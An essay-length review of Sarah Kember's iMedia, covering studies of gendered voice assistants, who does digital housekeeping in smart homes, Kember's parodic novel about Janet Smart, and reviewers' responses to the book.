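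Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing Kember's phrase "sexual object" in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*. They played sexualised English-speaking voices from a popular commercial platform to a diverse group of listeners, who heard either a sexualised script or a neutral text. The listeners chose adjectives for each voice and described it in their own words. They used sexualised and submissive terms more often for the female-sounding voices, and associated the male-sounding ones more with dominance and positive traits. Ross and colleagues also found that the voices covered a narrow range of gender expression, most of it conventionally male or female and heterosexual.

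The platform marketed these voices as sexual, so the results don't apply to an assistant that sets kitchen timers. But they do show that the product fits Kember's description in at least one part of the market.

In another experiment, a difference between male and female voices may have come from something other than gender. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) tested whether listeners could tell an introverted synthetic voice from an extroverted one. The 195 people who heard female voices could, but the 193 who heard male voices could not. The introverted male voice also had a noticeable accent from the southern United States, which may have confused the listeners, so the result doesn't establish that people listen for personality more closely in women.

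An assistant can also present itself as male or female through text alone. For *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to perform a gender, set at random on a seven-point scale, in written conversation. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, had five conversations and rated the chatbot's gender after each one. Critics who concentrate on voices will miss assistants that present a gender in writing.

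All these experiments measure what people think of a machine, so they don't test UNESCO's warning about how assistants affect what people think of women. A listener who calls a voice submissive may have accepted a stereotype, or may have recognised one and disliked it. To test the warning, researchers could give some families a compliant assistant with a woman's voice and others the same assistant with a man's, then compare how the children speak to women after several months. Without such a study, the claim that assistants teach people to expect obedience from women is plausible but unproven.

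A female persona may also do harm more directly, by affecting the help people receive, whatever they think of the voice. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* cites work by Levy and others showing that assigning a gender to an AI model can shift its judgments, even when its core outputs stay the same.

### Who does the work in a smart home?

Kember's claim about traditional roles is easier to study in households, where researchers can ask who does what. *Who really benefits from smart tech at home?* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a man called Hugo who noticed that his wife looked stressed while cooking. He installed a smart clock with Alexa in the kitchen so that she could manage several timers at once. Hugo meant well and the clock may have helped, but it left the cooking to his wife.

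Researchers call work like Hugo's digital housekeeping. Helene Fiane Teigen, who studied Norwegian homes with at least three internet-connected devices, told OsloMet, her university, that it includes researching a gadget before buying it, setting it up and fixing it when it goes wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner may save a few hours of cleaning, but it needs more of this work than an ordinary vacuum.

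Men do most of the digital housekeeping. UTS cites a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which 72 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women said they set up their family's smart devices. The figures total more than 100 per cent, so some couples must share the job or disagree about who does it. Aagaard (2022) found a similar pattern in Denmark through interviews and home tours. The sample was small, with 26 participants from 15 households according to Aagaard's thesis, *Resisting or embracing the smart home?*, but such tours can reveal work that a survey would miss. Aagaard observed that digital housekeeping overlaps with jobs usually associated with women, such as decorating and the mental work of planning for a household.

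This isn't obviously bad for women. If setting up the heating counts as housework, men in smart homes do more housework than the usual statistics record, and Teigen's study raises the possibility that counting it would make the division of housework look fairer. But the women Teigen interviewed tended to regard the devices as the man's hobby, and some wanted him to do more of the traditional chores instead, as OsloMet reports. The men often took their families' wishes into account, for example by keeping ordinary light switches for a partner who preferred them.

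The person who sets up a device also decides what it records and who can use it. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, found that in many of the workers' own households men managed the settings and permissions, while women were more often "passenger users" whose data the devices collected. But the workers generally felt they had a say over the technology at home, unlike in their employers' houses. Being an employee can therefore affect someone's control over the technology as much as being a woman does. The study also shows that people still clean smart homes for a living, a job Schmidt and Cohen gave to robots.

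Men's opinions may help keep the arrangement in place, since a man who assumes that his partner can't change the settings is unlikely to show her how. In a survey for *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), people judged whether the others in their home could configure and use an internet-connected system. Men rated women's ability and willingness to configure one lower than women did. Men also expected the other men in their home to be better at using one than the women, while women expected both to be equally good. The survey recorded opinions and did not test skill.

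Interviews and one-off surveys like these can't establish how a couple lived before they had the devices. They are weaker evidence for Kember's claim that smart technology brings old roles back than for the more modest claim that it fits into an unequal division of labour and sometimes gives men a new kind of control.

The pattern also varies between households. *Energy personas in Danish households* (2025) describes one type of household in which the man monitors energy use and the woman does the traditional housekeeping, and another in which the couple share the monitoring more equally. It also cites research by Aagaard and Madsen, who found that the man was often the competent user in "frontrunner" households (early enthusiasts for smart technology), while other households could share the skills more evenly. If this holds more widely, studies that recruit enthusiasts will overstate men's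 role in smart homes.

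## Why does the book include fiction, and what did reviewers make of it?

About a fifth of *iMedia* is fiction. Kember thinks technology companies persuade people by telling stories, so feminists need stories of their own as well as criticism. She includes two excerpts from *A Day in the Life of Janet Smart*, a science fiction novel she was still writing. The heroine shares her first name with the woman who bakes bread in Microsoft's video, but this Janet has a government job, a five-year-old daughter and trouble with her household equipment. Reviewers liked the experiment, although Saramifar and Genova had doubts about parts of the surrounding argument.

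### A day with Janet Smart

The novel is set under "Global Democratic Capitalism". *Smart writing*, by Genova, explains that this system has perfected citizenship, which it defines as people's actual and potential capacity to consume. Janet works for a government agency that monitors citizens' "pre-consumption", according to Gotkin. The agency does this with a humanoid predictive analytics system, which forecasts behaviour from data.

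"Pre-consumption" seems to mean shopping that people haven't done yet. Schmidt and Cohen present the same idea as a convenience when the computer in their imagined apartment predicts a coffee shortage. Kember sets it in a government office in a country that judges citizens by what they might buy.

In one scene, Janet has trouble using speech recognition to remotely control a household system, which her daughter has named "fart". The joke brings back the people and small jobs missing from Schmidt and Cohen's story, where spoken instructions simply work and nobody has to name a device, set it up or live with a child's choice of name.

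Kember makes a similar joke about universities, in which a body again disrupts a system meant to produce tidy data. In *Why publish?* (2016), an article based on her inaugural professorial lecture, she mocks the attempt to measure the value of research in numbers. She quotes Samuel Beckett's character Molloy, who counts 315 farts in nineteen hours and marvels at how mathematics helps you to know yourself.

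The novel also has a darker scene, in which Janet watches herself in a "Moogle Earthtechnics Bio-Home", designed for the first people to live on Mars. This future had horrified her earlier, when she realised that her daughter might be an ideal candidate for the mission. Janet could lose her daughter to this future, whereas the woman in Corning's film has nothing to fear from the pictures she sees of herself. The scene helps to explain why Gotkin calls the parody "complex and moving" as well as funny.

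In *Why publish?*, Kember describes Janet as an unlikely and already overworked superhero whose superpower is writing. Kember expected smart environments to replace writing in the very near future, with people communicating by turning their heads or clapping their hands. She was only partly right, because people now type long requests to chatbots, although the software often does the rest of the writing.

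### Why criticism is not enough

Kember opens the abstract of her introduction by saying that the industry "is making up stories about the world". She takes these stories seriously because they work. In a passage quoted by Genova, she writes that Corning revealed "how effective stories themselves are at in-forming their audience" and at writing viewers into the future they describe. A viewer who pictures herself in a glass kitchen may wonder when she will get one without asking whether she wants it.

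A critic can point out that Microsoft's Janet does all the baking without giving viewers an alternative to imagine. Gotkin argues that the "academic and typing left", as the political theorist Jodi Dean called it, has been content to criticise for too long and has produced few lasting stories, while corporate capitalism has produced many.

Gotkin's point is too harsh on feminists, who had been writing science fiction for decades. The FemaleMan, a figure Kember admires in Haraway's work, takes its name from Joanna Russ's 1975 novel *The Female Man*. The point applies better to media theory, where scholars seldom publish novels.

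Kember had a personal reason for mixing fiction with academic writing. In 2011, she published *The Optical Effects of Lightning*, a novel about nineteenth-century encounters between science and literature. An editor at a well-known publishing house told her he liked this combination very much, except for the science. She was advised to take the science out of her science fiction, on the grounds that men don't buy novels by women and women don't like science. Kember tells this story in *Why publish?*, where she says "yes, and no" when addressing whether she took the advice. She argues that there is no real division between creative and academic writing.

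She also writes hoaxes, including an open letter about the discovery of a Martian microbe and a protocol for cloning a human being, with methods and results. At public performances, she leaves the audience to guess which parts are true. This is in tension with her attack on the industry's deceptions. Gotkin welcomes the contradiction and praises *iMedia* as "a sophisticated deployment of deceit" against corporate capitalism. The novel doesn't need that defence, since nobody will mistake the Moogle Bio-Home for a real product. But a successful hoax works much like Corning's film, which shows products that don't exist yet as part of ordinary life.

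### "Write!"

Kember sets out her programme in the second part of the manifesto, "Tell a Her Story: On Writing as Queer Feminist Praxis". Praxis is action guided by theory, and Gotkin explains queer feminist praxis as writing that overturns masculinist stories by telling them differently.

In a passage reproduced in *Kember 2016*, Kember argues that the manifesto remains a hostile form because the societies that produce it still rank men above women. She disagrees with some scholars who think manifestos have outgrown their early violence and become playful. She thinks a manifesto can be both angry and self-aware, and in *Why publish?* she praises Haraway for combining the two in "run fast, bite hard", the motto of a manifesto about dogs.

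Kember also takes the method of diffraction from Haraway. Waves that pass through a narrow gap spread out and interfere with one another, so the pattern on the far side differs from what went in, whereas a mirror returns a copy of whatever is in front of it. In writing, diffraction means reading one text or idea through another to see what changes. *Kember 2016* quotes Haraway's description of it as engaging with a world that includes "other worlders, other storytellers", and contrasts this with Harman, who in Kember's view only reflects the world.

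The order of the chapters shows how this works. Kember criticises the treatment of women in smart media in "Ubiquitous Women", and the first excerpt from the novel follows immediately. The woman from the promotional kitchen reappears there with a daughter to worry about and a speech recognition system that fails. A weakness of the method is that any two texts placed side by side will produce some difference, and the metaphor provides no way to tell whether that difference is worth having.

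Kember's other model is Hélène Cixous, a French Algerian writer and theorist. In "The Laugh of the Medusa", an essay from the 1970s, Cixous urged women to write themselves into literature and turned the monster of Greek myth into a beautiful, laughing woman. In Kember's paraphrase, Cixous asks what writing can still do to change things, rather than what writing is. Near the end of *iMedia*, Kember repeats the essay's command, "Write!", as one answer to the old political question of what is to be done. Genova quotes a version of the question that asks what people should do "as citizens". The novel in Kember's book defines citizens by their capacity to consume, which makes telling them to write a pointed reply.

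Parody is a risky way to follow this advice, because it repeats what it mocks. Janet Smart is one more woman in a smart home, and a reader who misses the joke may see only that. Kember admits in her conclusion, in a passage quoted in *Kember 2016*, that parody and irony can "reinforce as much as subvert sexism and misogyny". She recommends them anyway, "despite or because of their instability", and calls this position somewhat perverse. Kember makes a related point in the abstract of her 2015 article on humour, where she describes humour as politically undecidable, meaning that whether a joke is feminist or sexist depends on how it is used.

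Kember criticised Bogost's story about the bunny suit even though it was ironic, and a hostile reader could treat Janet Smart the same way. But Kember suggests only that humour might prevent smart systems from closing politics off completely, not that it can be a final basis for politics.

### Potential and potentia

Writing takes time, and the women in Kember's examples have little of it. At the end of "Ubiquitous Women", in a passage Genova quotes, Kember distinguishes two kinds of time. Potential is the "finely grained and ingrained clock time that carves out women's work", and potentia is "the life-times of women's diverse becomings". The work schedule that appears beside the stove in the glass kitchen belongs to potential, while potentia covers whatever the woman at the stove might become over an unscheduled life.

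Bassett, Kember and O’Riordan later gave a clearer illustration in *Furious* (2020), with a modern Cinderella whose bathroom mirror displays a punishing list of meetings before she has brushed her teeth and whose car windscreen counts down the seconds to her destination. She is "both potential and potentia" and cannot choose which to be.

Kember arrives at this pair by criticising Rosi Braidotti and Elizabeth Grosz, feminist philosophers whom Genova describes as vitalist, meaning they treat life as a creative force. Braidotti argues for an affirmative politics, which builds on what people are able to become instead of dwelling on what is wrong. Kember objects that this "restores rather than abandons oppositional thinking" (*Kember 2016*), because preferring affirmation to negativity still treats them as opposites. She makes the same objection to Bennett and, Genova reports, to Grosz.

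Genova finds it unclear how Kember's own distinction between clock time and open time can provide an alternative. This is a strong objection, because the distinction looks like another opposition, and it is obvious which side a reader should prefer. The passage in *Furious*, which came out after Genova's review, partly answers the objection by putting both kinds of time into the same woman's day, but it offers her no way to deal with a full diary.

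Genova thinks the book's form helps it make its point about time. An essay, a manifesto and a novel move at different speeds and relate differently to the present and the future, so a reader experiences several kinds of time in one short book. The novel's title supports this. Corning called its film "A Day Made of Glass", and Schmidt and Cohen describe a busy morning in which every task runs smoothly into the next. Kember gives Janet a day too, but interrupts it with seventeen pages of manifesto. But someone who skipped the essays might think the book was just badly organised.

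### Three reviews

Gotkin, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, was the most enthusiastic reviewer. He wrote in the journal Catalyst in July 2016 that if he had finished the book with any confidence about how to review it, he would have missed its moral. He thought the Cinderella chapter was the best of the essays. His one quibble was that Kember calls the excerpts from the novel "interludes", which implies that they interrupt the argument, when he thought they advanced it. He judged the book by its own aims and didn't test its claims about technology or philosophy.

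Saramifar, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books in 2016, admired its imagination and unconventional style. But he warned that readers need to be familiar with continental feminist philosophy and with debates about material culture, the study of how people make and use things. He suggested that newcomers might still learn about these subjects by reading the book.

Saramifar also complained that Kember treats debates about objects as a distraction from gender inequality and consumerism. Scholars had already written a good deal about gendered objects and consumption, so he is right that studying objects doesn't have to mean ignoring women. Kember's case would be stronger if she confined it to object-oriented ontology, since the earlier research doesn't excuse Bogost and Harman if they left gender out.

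The most searching review is Genova's, in Radical Philosophy (February 2018). Genova calls the book ambitious and Kember's handling of her many sources skilful if "sometimes frenetic". She notes that Kember criticises almost every thinker except Cixous and the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. She also thinks the polemical tone sometimes makes the book imprecise and obscure, and gives the discussion of potential and potentia as an example.

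Genova's most important doubt is about the power Kember gives to writing. Kember calls it "the principal mechanism of deconstruction" and credits it with destroying order and creating openings for politics, but Genova is wary of treating any technique as inherently subversive. Kember's own example of Corning is the best evidence for this doubt, since the company tells stories very well and does so to promote glass. Genova herself notes that a skilful storyteller need not have an ethical position.

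She doesn't reject Kember's approach, though. She argues that feminist writers have to take responsibility for the worlds their writing helps to create. On this view, Janet Smart is feminist because of what Kember does with her, and parody has no inherent advantage.

None of the three reviewers compares the book's readership with the audience of Corning's popular video. *iMedia* cost £45 in hardback when Genova reviewed it, and Saramifar didn't recommend it to beginners. If companies succeed because their stories reach people, a counter-story in an academic monograph is at a large disadvantage. Kember acknowledges the general problem in *Why publish?*, where she complains that much of what scholars publish is hardly read by their colleagues, and that putting research online for free doesn't make it readable.

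### What came next

Kember's novel, *A Day in the Life of Janet Smart*, does not seem to have been published, though a popular edition would have tested her argument better. She was still writing the novel in summer 2016, and the Goldsmiths staff page does not include it among her publications up to 2024. The page is weak evidence, however, because it still describes a 2012 book as her latest monograph.

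Kember continued the argument with Caroline Bassett and Kate O'Riordan in *Furious*, which Pluto Press published in November 2019. Janet appears briefly as the owner of a smart kitchen, alongside John, who has a "kitted out car". Bassett and colleagues also return to glass and the Cinderella story. They observe that Monsanto made its 1950s kitchen out of melamine and Microsoft makes its kitchen out of glass, but both put Cinderella in it. They propose to "twist their tales and write our own".

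Kember and her co-authors call themselves "peons", or menial labourers, partly because they think digital culture undervalues the work of writing. They concede that readers may find this hard to believe of white Western professors with good jobs. Kember had criticised Bogost and Harman for leaving themselves out of their descriptions, and here she and her co-authors describe themselves, even where doing so weakens their claim.

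One chapter responds to a scientific story about the genome with the life of one woman, "my mother". In their preface, Bassett and colleagues explain that people describe the genome as scaling up from an individual to a whole species, with a promise of better lives to come. The chapter applies Kember's complaint about scale without relying on parody, so it avoids the risk of a joke misfiring. They also admit that the chapter can expose the fable of the genome and tell it differently, but in this case cannot undo what happened.

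In another chapter, Kember returns to the automated home. She argues that predictions about the end of work lack ambition because they stay within the old divisions between home and work, and she asks what feminists might imagine instead. The last chapter offers propositions that could contribute to a manual. "Write!" gives little guidance to anyone who wants to change how companies build smart homes, and a manual would at least have to be more specific.

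In a 2026 article on how artists and designers imagine future homes, cultural studies scholars cited *iMedia* among several works showing that popular and commercial visions of smart living revolve around convenience and productivity. They worried that their discipline was better at criticising than at proposing solutions, and looked to artists for other ideas of what a smart home could be. Kember invented Janet Smart for much the same reason.
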